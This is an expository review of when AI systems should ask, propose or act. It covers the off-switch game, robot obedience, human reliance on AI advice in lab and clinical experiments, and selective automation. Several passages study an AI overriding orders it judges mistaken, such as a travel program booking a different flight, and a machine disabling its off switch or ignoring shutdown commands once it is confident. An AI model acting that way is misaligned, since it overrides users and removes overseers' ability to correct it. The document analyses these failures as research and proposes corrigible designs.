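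*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's approach to modern AI agents. It adds an option between asking and acting, which is to offer a suggestion or draft that the user can reject. It also subtracts separate costs for interruptions, questions, mistaken actions and loss of privacy.

How much effort a question takes to answer depends partly on how specific it is. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much. The agent should ask for those two details, because a general request for more information leaves the user to work out what is missing. When the agent needs approval for a major step, it should name the action and its key details so that the user knows what they are approving.

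### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modeled the choice between proposing and acting as a game between a person and a robot to find out when the robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but does not know exactly what that is.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act without letting the person intervene, which corresponds to automatic use. It can propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

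Suppose the robot can either book a trip for someone or propose it first. It estimates a 70% chance that the trip is worth $100 to the person and a 30% chance that it would leave them $100 worse off. Booking has an expected value of $40. If the robot proposes the trip, a rational person who knows their own preferences will accept it when it is good and refuse it when it is bad, so proposing has an expected value of 0.7 × $100, or $70.

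Whatever its estimates are, a robot that defers to a rational person never does worse than one that always acts or one that never acts. The person allows every action with a positive value and blocks every harmful one, which leaves a value of zero. Deferring is strictly better than both alternatives if the robot thinks the action could turn out either way, because always acting includes the harmful actions and never acting gives up the good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off in expectation.

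This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and human error can reverse it. The table shows the expected value of the trip at different levels of certainty, including for a person who gives the wrong answer 5% of the time:

| Robot's estimate that the trip is good | Act | Propose to a person who never errs | Propose to a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | $40 | $70 | $65 |
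| 90% | $80 | $90 | $85 |
| 99% | $98 | $99 | $94 |
| 100% | $100 | $100 | $95 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, proposing an action is better than taking it if the person's error rate is lower than the robot's estimate of its own. This is the same comparison made earlier between the person's accuracy and the aid's. A robot that is completely certain has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

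When a wrong action would lose much more than a right one would gain, it can make sense for a machine to defer to a person who errs more often than it does. Suppose the machine is 99% sure that an action will gain $100, but there is a 1% chance that it will lose $5,000. Acting is worth $49 on average, while proposing the action to a person who errs 5% of the time is worth about $92. Proposing remains better until the person errs about a third of the time, because even an unreliable check prevents most of the large losses.

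In the original model, people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. The probability that the person allows an action worth *U* is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable person. With β at $25, they would allow an action worth $100 about 98% of the time, but one worth $10 only 60% of the time. If the robot's estimate of the value follows a normal distribution, the advantage of proposing over the best alternative is:

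variance of the estimate × responsiveness − size of the average × probability of correction

Responsiveness is how much the probability of approval increases, on average, as the action gets better. A correction is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. Uncertainty makes the first term larger. The second term is the loss if the corrections were random. If the person's choices were unrelated to the action's value, responsiveness would be zero and the robot would have no reason to wait for them.

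*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

A robot made more uncertain than its evidence justifies would defer more but be less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerated uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

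The result that deferring never loses also assumes that asking is free. At 99% certainty, proposing the trip to a perfect judge gains only $1, so asking isn't worthwhile if the interruption costs more than that. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a cost of deferring to the game. This works much like Horvitz's upper threshold, above which the program should act without asking.

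For asking to be useful, the person must also know enough to judge the proposal. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when each side has information the other lacks, acting without waiting for approval can be the best policy even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, a program may have confirmed that every file in a folder has a backup, while the user sees only a request to delete the folder. A sensible user might refuse every time, although deletion would be harmless and free up space. If the program can show the user the backup, there is again a reason to ask.

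### Should robots obey orders?

In the off-switch game, the robot proposes and the person responds. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies the reverse case, in which the person gives a series of orders and the robot decides whether to follow each one. An obedient robot follows every order. The alternative is a robot that treats the orders as evidence about what the person wants and chooses the action that best fits everything it has learned.

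Milli and colleagues proved that if a robot's model of the person is correct, the best policy for inferring preferences does at least as well on average as obedience. The two policies are the same only if the person never gives a mistaken order. Over time, the robot learns the person's preferences and follows only the orders that serve them. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn from them because their orders are less informative.

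This robot overrides the person and can tell good orders from bad ones. It gets that ability from a record of past choices, and loses it if the record is misleading or the robot misinterprets it.

Suppose a travel program is built on the assumption that people care only about low prices and short journeys. A user wants to land near her mother's home, so she orders a flight that is slower and more expensive than another. No preferences that the program can represent would make this the best flight, so it treats her order as a mistake and books the other one. The program's model is missing a feature, which is something that matters to the user but that the model leaves out.

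Milli and colleagues simulated robots choosing among ten actions. Robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than if they had followed every order. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Designers should therefore prefer a model with too many features to one with too few.

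They also proposed a test for features missing from a robot's model. A common way for a robot to infer a person's preferences is to choose those that make the person's orders most likely. A robot that does this should almost always agree with the first order, since nearly any single order makes sense under some preferences. The robot can obey for a trial period and check how often it would have followed each order if that order had been the first. If the rate is well below 100%, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. With a trial of ten orders, this test improved results for robots with missing features and did not worsen them for the others. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

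### Certain and wrong

The arguments for letting a machine act when it is certain assume that its certainty is justified. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a mistake in how programmers specify the machine's possible goals can remove its reason to follow a shutdown command. The machine uses the command only as information about what people value, so if its model already rules out their actual values, it can't learn them from any command.

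Suppose a robot is 99.9% sure that its actions are good, but only 90% of them are. Each good action gains $100, each bad one loses $100, and the person judging them errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates that it should defer only to someone who errs less than 0.1% of the time, so it acts, for an average gain of $80. Deferring to the person would have gained an average of $85. The difference would be far larger if each bad action lost much more than $100.

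More learning does not necessarily solve this. A machine that is uncertain about people's wishes may do better to study them before it acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needed and only then decide. Once it has learned all it can, its remaining uncertainty gives it no reason to defer, which critics call the problem of "fully updated deference". As *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised this objection to the approach of Stuart Russell, a co-author of both the off-switch and the obedience papers. Ignoring corrections would do little harm if the machine had learned people's true preferences, but a machine with a flawed model could finish learning just as confidently and would then ignore the corrections it needed.

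One response is to design the machine to defer to people regardless of how uncertain it is. Carey suggests looking for systems that follow shutdown commands as long as one small, verified part works, even if the rest of the model is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses separate objectives for this purpose, including one for keeping the off switch working. Such a machine would also obey a mistaken shutdown command, so its designers give up some value in ordinary cases to limit the damage when its model is wrong.

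For everyday software, *Proactive Service Agents* similarly recommends that no expected benefit, however large, should outweigh the need for authorisation. *Designing for Doubt* adds that an organisation's policy should define which actions need approval and attach the requirement to specific tools, instead of leaving the AI to judge from the wording of a request. Such strict rules waste some of the person's time on approving actions that would have turned out well. They are most valuable for expensive, irreversible actions, where the threshold for acting is close to certainty and a small error in the machine's confidence can change the decision.

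## Experiments on how well people use machine advice

Requiring a person to approve an action prevents harm only if the person notices when the action is wrong. Experimenters can measure how often people notice, because they know the right answer to every case and control how often the aid errs. For choosing between advising and automating, the most useful experiments test the person alone, the aid alone, and the person with the aid on the same task.

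### What an ideal pair would achieve

The pump example used a formula from signal detection theory for the best that two sources with unrelated errors can do together. To see where it comes from, suppose a person and an aid each have noisy evidence about whether a product is faulty. The best way to combine their evidence is to add it up, giving each source a weight equal to its own *d*′. In the total, the average gap between faulty and sound products is then the sum of the two squared *d*′ values, and the standard deviation of the noise is the square root of that sum. Dividing the gap by the noise gives:

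*d*′ of the pair = √(*d*′ of the person² + *d*′ of the aid²)

If the two kinds of case are equally common, a person with a *d*′ of 2 can be right 84% of the time and an aid with a *d*′ of 3 can be right 93% of the time. The formula gives the pair a *d*′ of 3.6, which means they can be right 96% of the time.

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how well people use an aid's advice. In three experiments, 113 people looked at patterns of blue and orange dots and judged which colour was more common. The split was about 52 to 48, so the task was hard. On some trials, an aid gave its answer first. The researchers told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time, and showed them after every trial whether they had answered correctly.

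People were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid. They would have gained another three percentage points by copying it. The researchers compared the results with seven strategies. A positive number in the table means the strategy would have produced a higher *d*′ than people achieved.

| Strategy | Predicted *d*′ minus actual *d*′ |
|---|---|
| Weight both sources' evidence by its quality | +1.00 |
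| Weight both sources' evidence equally | +0.92 |
| See only the aid's answer, and demand the ideal amount of evidence before contradicting it | +0.69 |
| Answer "blue" only if both say blue | +0.46 |
| Always follow whichever source is better | +0.29 |
| When the two disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| When the two disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

The sixth strategy came closest, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance. But people were probably not using it, because their tendency to answer "orange" after the aid indicated "orange" was much weaker than the strategy predicts. Two other explanations fitted the choices about equally well. Each person may have deferred to the aid at a fixed rate, with rates ranging from never to always. Or people may have required more evidence before contradicting the aid, but adjusted their threshold only about half as far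 as they should have. Bartlett and McCarley thought the second explanation more plausible.

The third strategy shows how well a person could have done by accepting the aid's answer nearly every time. With a *d*′ of 2, the best policy is to reject about 37% of the aid's wrong answers and 1% of its right ones. This gives an accuracy of about 95%, less than two points above the aid's own.

In two of the experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence as a number, but people did no better with the number than without it. Awarding points for right answers did not clearly help either.

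### Good aids, poor aids and feedback

People may underuse a good aid and overuse a poor one. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) had 80 students sort faulty products from sound ones, first alone and then with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. All practised with feedback, and half continued to get it during the test.

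| | Person alone, *d*′ | Aid alone, *d*′ | Together without feedback, *d*′ | Together with feedback, *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid (90%) | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Worse aid (70%) | 1.8 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students working alone. Feedback brought them almost up to the aid's level. Students with the worse aid did worse than they would have alone, whether or not they got feedback.

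The second group would have done better to ignore the aid. Wiczorek and Meyer wrote that it could not have helped these students, but it could have if its errors were unrelated to theirs. A student who gave its answers the right small weight could then have been correct about 84% of the time, compared with about 81% alone, though that weight is difficult to find.

The students rated their trust in the better aid about as highly as their confidence in themselves, although the aid was much more accurate than they were. But their confidence did not predict how much they used either aid, so overconfidence may not be the reason. Wiczorek and Meyer suggested that people think of the task as teamwork, following some of the aid's advice because someone has supplied the aid to help them, and rejecting some because they feel they should contribute.

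### When advice starts to make the decision

An aid can also partly determine a decision that is formally a person's to make. In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) studied this with a simulated air-traffic task. People judged whether aircraft would come too close to each other, with help from aids that were right 75% or 95% of the time. Compared with working alone, people were more accurate when the aid was right and less accurate when it was wrong. When they correctly rejected wrong advice, they took longer than on matching cases without an aid. The 95% aid influenced their choices more than the 75% aid did.

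The researchers fitted a model that treats a decision as a race between two answers, "conflict" and "no conflict". Evidence for each builds up while the person looks at the aircraft, and the first answer to reach a threshold is chosen. Advice can hold back the answer it contradicts, so that the person still needs evidence from the screen to decide, or it can count as evidence itself, moving the recommended answer towards the threshold before the person has seen much.

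People mostly used the 75% aid in the first way and the 95% aid in the second. In an earlier experiment, *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 people made 2,400 decisions each and used a 90% aid in the first way. So people may check a more accurate aid less independently, even when the rules keep a person in charge, which weakens the case for paying someone to catch its rare errors.

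### The meta-analysis of 106 experiments

Results from laboratory tasks with dots and simulated aircraft might be misleading. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments provided 370 measurements of people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to writing. The paper compares them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A *g* of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

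On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination performed worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (−0.54), but better than people alone where people were better (+0.46). The seven sets of clinical decisions discussed earlier divide in the same way.

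In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. When classifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have scored 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. People using the AI came much closer to that score on the birds than on the reviews.

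Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible for the hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than guessing. But the pattern could arise even if people were equally good at judging advice on every task. Suppose someone choosing between two options rejects 60% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice on every task. With an aid that is right 73% of the time, they score 82%, nine points higher than the aid alone. With an aid that is right 93% of the time, they score 88%, five points lower than the aid alone.

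The type of task also mattered. Combining people with AI reduced performance on decisions between fixed options (−0.27) but appeared to improve it on open-ended work such as writing or making images (+0.19). The improvement came from only 34 measurements and could have been chance, though the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Someone editing an AI's draft can keep the good paragraphs and rewrite the rest, which isn't possible with a choice such as whether to perform surgery.

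These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. Results varied widely between experiments, and the participants ranged from doctors to students and people paid to do small online jobs. The analysis left out tasks that only a person and an AI together can do, and it reflects the arrangements that researchers chose to study. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Using the better of two measured averages as the standard makes that standard slightly too high, because chance tends to inflate the higher average.

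The overall loss may also depend on which years' studies are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found neither an overall loss nor an overall gain when they used only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

Most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

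Combinations of a person and an AI scored −0.17 relative to the better of the two without feedback and +0.12 with it. The difference was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers, at −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it. This makes sense, because someone who never learns the right answer cannot learn which explanations accompany mistakes.

But the evidence is weak. Only 24 measurements combined explanations with feedback, and their average could plausibly be below zero. None of those studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. Wiczorek and Meyer did make that comparison and found that feedback helped people use the better aid, but not outperform it. Bartlett and McCarley's participants got feedback after every trial and still did worse than the aid. Feedback probably helps people use good advice, but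 it does not reliably produce complementarity. In many real decisions, feedback also comes late or never.

### The pattern with generative AI

Most systems in the 2024 analysis were older programs that classified images or made predictions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read studies and extract the numbers. By October 2026, the new analysis covered 1,955 measurements from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis.

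The pattern was the same. People with generative AI scored +0.53 against people alone and −0.35 against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Removing unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of the work, although those experiments may have differed in other ways.

Fewer than 9% of the measurements came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the rest can be used only to test for augmentation. The automated method may also have introduced mistakes. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI agent agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading.

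### Radiologists and physicians

Medical experiments test people who are experts at the task. The 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not do so consistently, because the radiologists combined them poorly with their own evidence, for example by treating the two as independent. The AI had no access to the history, so the result supports the 1989 argument that giving people information can be more useful than giving them a recommendation.

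*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an early chatbot trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without GPT-4. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily have been due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

One explanation was that the physicians did not know how to use a chatbot. They chose what to type, so some may never have seen the answer GPT-4 would have given to the full case. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined chat records from two trials. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, some pasted parts of it, some wrote a summary, and others typed short queries as if using a search engine. No single approach led to higher scores, which suggests that the problem was at least partly in how physicians used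 the replies.

GPT-4 was more helpful for deciding how to treat patients. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians answered questions about five cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, access to GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

Later trials presented the AI's answer directly. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 physicians a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case, compared its view with the physician's and commented on where they disagreed. Physicians scored 75% using only conventional resources such as medical databases, 82% when they answered before consulting the AI, and 85% when the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87% according to the detailed results and 90% according to the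 summary. The difference between the AI and the assisted physicians could be due to chance, partly because the researchers graded only 30 of the AI's answers. A better design narrowed the gap seen in Goh's trial, but the assisted physicians still did not beat the AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians on questions about skin disease. Physicians answered each question, saw the answer from a program called CORA and the passages it cited from medical texts, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions, and 37 of the 46 physicians improved. The researchers' counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the same cases.

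Physicians kept a right answer 31 times when CORA's was wrong, but kept a wrong answer 61 times when CORA's was right. To beat a more accurate aid like CORA, they needed the first number to be larger than the second.

In a wider review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that clinicians using a language model did not always outperform the model alone, though they called the evidence highly uncertain.

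Trials lag behind the technology. CORA used Llama 4 Scout, which hospitals can run on their own computers. On a larger set of skin disease questions, CORA was right 93% of the time when it used GPT-5 instead, and newer models have since overtaken GPT-5. Stronger models are also increasing the number of medical tasks on which the AI is better alone. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a test on emergency cases in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis 67% of the time, compared with 55% for physicians. But these were written cases with the relevant facts already collected, and an AI may do less well when someone must first examine the patient.

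### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. The same person can do both. In the notation used earlier, the rate of over-reliance is *f* and the rate of under-reliance is 1 − *s*.

People can rely far too much on machine advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The paper also describes a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI were less careful and did worse at evaluating CVs than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

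Neither result shows how often such harm occurs in ordinary use, which depends on how often the AI is wrong. CORA's users over-relied on it, giving up a right answer for its wrong one, in 35% of the cases where they could have. They under-relied on it, keeping a wrong answer when CORA's was right, in 36% of the cases where that was possible. But over-reliance led to 17 wrong answers and under-reliance led to 61, because CORA was right in most of the disagreements. Over-reliance may still be the greater danger if the aid's errors are much more harmful than the person's.

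Experts may be especially likely to reject advice. The medical reference service epocrates summarised an argument that people were reluctant to follow algorithms in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice, and that those with the most expertise were the most reluctant. Similarly, in the baseball experiment described earlier, people who knew more used the statistical rule less.

People also spend time on worthless advice. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, had 36 students sort shapes into two categories with an aid that was right 82% of the time, an aid that was right half the time, or no aid. Students could have ignored the second aid, but they answered more slowly with it than with no aid, even though they had feedback after every trial. This delay is a small version of the burden that Lehner and colleagues assumed in 1989. Zhang and colleagues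 also cite a review suggesting that aids may do more harm than good once their accuracy falls below about 70% to 75%.

### Explanations

Designers often hope that explanations will help users reject wrong advice. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Later evidence suggests that they can make people accept more advice of both kinds. CORA's citations worked like explanations, and the physicians judged whether each cited passage supported its answer. These are the results for disagreements in which either the physician or CORA was right:

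| Physician's view of the citations | Rejected CORA's right answer | Accepted CORA's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 28 of 121 (23%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supported it | 33 of 50 (66%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When the citations seemed to support CORA's advice, physicians under-relied on it much less and over-relied on it much more. Citations that seemed unsupportive were of some use as a warning, since CORA was wrong more often in those cases, but the physicians reacted to them too strongly. CORA was still right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where the citations seemed unsupportive, while the physicians ended up with the right answer in only 40.

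The study has little data on wrong advice. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. Chanda and colleagues recommend experiments that separately vary the quality of the citations and the correctness of the answer.

An explanation given before the task may work better. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had people steer a simulated ship to avoid collisions, using an aid that chose the correct direction 87.5% of the time. In an earlier study with a similar aid, people had followed only 71% of its recommendations: 89% of those to turn right, as the rules of the sea normally require, but only 63% of those to turn left. In the new experiment, the researchers told people that the aid took those rules into account, and people followed it more and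 steered more safely. But the researchers had also changed the aid to give the rules more weight, so people may have followed it more because they understood it better or because its advice was closer to what they already wanted to do.

### Displayed confidence

People seem to make little use of an aid's confidence when it is displayed, though it could reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance by flagging doubtful recommendations. The meta-analysis found no significant effect of displaying confidence, and Bartlett and McCarley's participants did no better when they could see the strength of the aid's evidence. In a second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, the half of participants who saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation neither used the advice better nor steered more safely than the rest.

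The possible gain from showing the strength of an aid's evidence can also be small. With the dot patterns, ideal use of the aid's answers alone would have given 95% accuracy, and ideal use of its evidence strength 96%. People reached 90%, so learning to override the aid less often would have helped them far more than a better display.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's advice should reduce over-reliance by protecting their independent judgement, but it may also increase under-reliance by making them more attached to that answer. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned physicians either to answer first or to see the AI's view first. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but physicians who saw the AI's view first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the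 patient.

With an AI that was usually right, deciding first therefore seems to have lowered accuracy somewhat. The trial did not report how physicians reacted to wrong suggestions, so it cannot show whether deciding first protected them from the AI's errors. The physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the chatbot, and the researchers saw signs that this shifted the AI's supposedly independent analysis towards those answers. A hospital that wants two independent opinions should therefore hide the physician's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the physician.

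## Automating the clear cases and referring the rest to people

With selective automation, an aid decides the cases it is likely to get right and refers the rest to a person. The person does not review the cases the aid decides, so they cannot wrongly reject its recommendations there. The result depends less on how well the person tells right advice from wrong and more on whether the aid's confidence shows where the person would do better.

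### When a program should decline to answer

The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow, who studied pattern-recognition programs in 1957 and again in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining to answer. A program should answer when its chance of being wrong is below *c*, and otherwise decline. If it is 90% sure of its answer, the expected penalty for giving that answer is 0.1, so it should answer only if *c* is greater than 0.1. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the rule for any measure of loss, under which a program should decline when the expected loss from answering is at least the penalty for declining.

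If *c* is 0.2 and the only answers are yes and no, the program should answer "yes" when the probability of yes is above 80%, answer "no" when it is below 20%, and decline in between. These thresholds work like Horvitz's for asking a user. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the program doesn't need to know the exact probability. Whether it is 88% or 96%, the answer is yes. If *c* is above 0.5, the program should never decline, because even a coin toss would have a lower expected loss.

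### Comparing the aid with the person

Chow's rule uses the same cost of declining for every case. That would suit a machine that passes illegible addresses to a clerk who reads them all equally well, but most people are better at some cases than others. Since 2018, researchers have developed an approach called learning to defer, in which the program also estimates how likely the person is to be right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives the basic rule, which is to refer a case when the person is at least as likely to be right as the program. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses a version that limits referrals to cases where the program's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than a set amount.

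Suppose an aid reports high confidence in 600 of 1,000 cases and low confidence in the other 400:

| Aid's confidence | Cases | Aid right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 570 (95%) | 510 (85%) |
| Low | 400 | 260 (65%) | 300 (75%) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 830 (83%) | 810 (81%) |

If the aid decides the high-confidence cases and the person decides the rest, they get 570 + 300 = 870 right, more than either would alone, and nobody has to spot a wrong recommendation. To do as well by reviewing all the aid's recommendations, the person would have to correct 40 more errors than they introduced.

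The gain disappears if the aid's difficult cases are just as difficult for the person. If the person got only 60% of the low-confidence cases right, the mixed policy would score 810 and the aid should decide every case. The person's accuracy on the high-confidence cases doesn't matter, because the person never sees those cases.

Referrals also take time. In the table, 400 referrals produce 40 extra right decisions, or one for every ten. If each referral costs $6 in the person's time, the policy is worthwhile only if each extra right decision is worth more than $60.

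The best policy for referring cases may change during the day as a person's accuracy changes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. If the person in the table lost the same 11 points, they would get 64% of the low-confidence cases right, slightly less than the aid. Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks the person's recent record and refers fewer cases when it worsens. In tests with simulated experts, it outperformed ordinary learning to defer. But it can measure the person's accuracy only on cases it refers, so if it stops referring cases, it cannot detect whether their accuracy has recovered.

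Giving each case entirely to the person or the machine can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) describes a problem in which two facts together settle the answer, but the person has only one and the machine has only the other. For example, a payment might be suspicious only if the card's home country differs from the country of purchase. If the clerk has only the first and the program only the second, each may be right half the time, and no way of dividing the cases between them does better, although someone with both facts would be right every time.

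### Human accuracy at each level of confidence

A designer therefore has to choose which cases to refer and what to tell the person about them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) presents a way to make both choices from one set of measurements.

Their method is for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. The AI gives a calibrated probability, *x*, that the answer is yes. The researchers then measure V(*x*), the share of cases that people get right when shown *x*. If the AI decided alone, it would choose the more likely answer and be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

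To decide which cases to refer, the designer compares the two at each value of *x*:

- If V(*x*) is at least max(*x*, 1 − *x*), refer the case to a person.
- If V(*x*) is lower, automate it, answering yes if *x* is above 50% and no if it is below.

A perfectly rational person who saw the AI's probability would be at least as accurate, on average, as the AI alone, so V(*x*) would never fall below the AI's accuracy. Automation could then save time but not improve accuracy. In this framework, automation improves accuracy only because people misuse the AI's probabilities.

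The shape of V also shows how much to disclose. The designer could show people the exact probability or blur it, for example by showing "50%" for a mixture of statements rated at 30% and 70%. If V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below it, people do at least as well with the exact figures. V might not be convex if people stopped trying whenever the AI seemed confident, in which case hiding some of its confidence could improve their decisions.

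The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are given, not on how it is worded. For example, they must do equally well when told that a statement has a 70% chance of being true and when told that the AI's estimate is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. This assumption holds for a rational person whose evidence is independent of the AI's, given whether the statement is true. It can also hold for people who give the AI too much or too little weight, or who put in less effort when it is confident.

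The assumption can fail when people and the AI share evidence. In the extreme case, a person has exactly the same evidence as the AI. If the AI's estimate is 50%, that person can only guess, and will be right half the time. If they hear instead that the estimate is equally likely to be 0% or 100%, the message still amounts to a 50% chance, but they can work out from their own evidence which estimate is correct, so they are always right.

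### The fact-checking experiment

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements drawn from Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements. For each statement, they saw the probability that it was true according to GPT-4o, then a leading model. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and were told after every answer whether the statement was true.

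People with the AI were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone was right 73.3% of the time. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. They would have done better to follow the AI when it put the chance below 33% or above 69%. They spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was sure were true than on those it rated at 50%.

V was approximately convex, so the method recommended automating decisions on statements with probabilities outside the 33–69% range and referring the rest to people, along with the exact probability. In September 2024, the researchers compared this policy with four others. About 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each policy.

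| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything, seeing one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything, seeing the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Automate confident cases, refer the rest without the probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Automate confident cases, refer the rest with the probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

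Selective automation beat both the AI alone and people who saw its probability for every statement. Showing people the probability for the referred statements added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The AI was unsure about these statements, so its probability gave people little information. Selective automation without showing the probability took the least human time, about 16 seconds per statement, counting automated statements as zero. The version that showed it took 20 seconds, partly because it referred more statements, and having people check every statement with the AI's help took 45.

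Even the best way of combining the AI's probabilities with people's own estimates would have been right only 75.3% of the time, so asking people for their estimates and giving them to the AI would have helped little in this task.

The predictions were furthest off for people working without the AI, who did 1.6 points better than expected. This is probably because statements the AI was sure about were also somewhat easier for people, which violates the assumption. The violation was small, and the main policies ranked as predicted.

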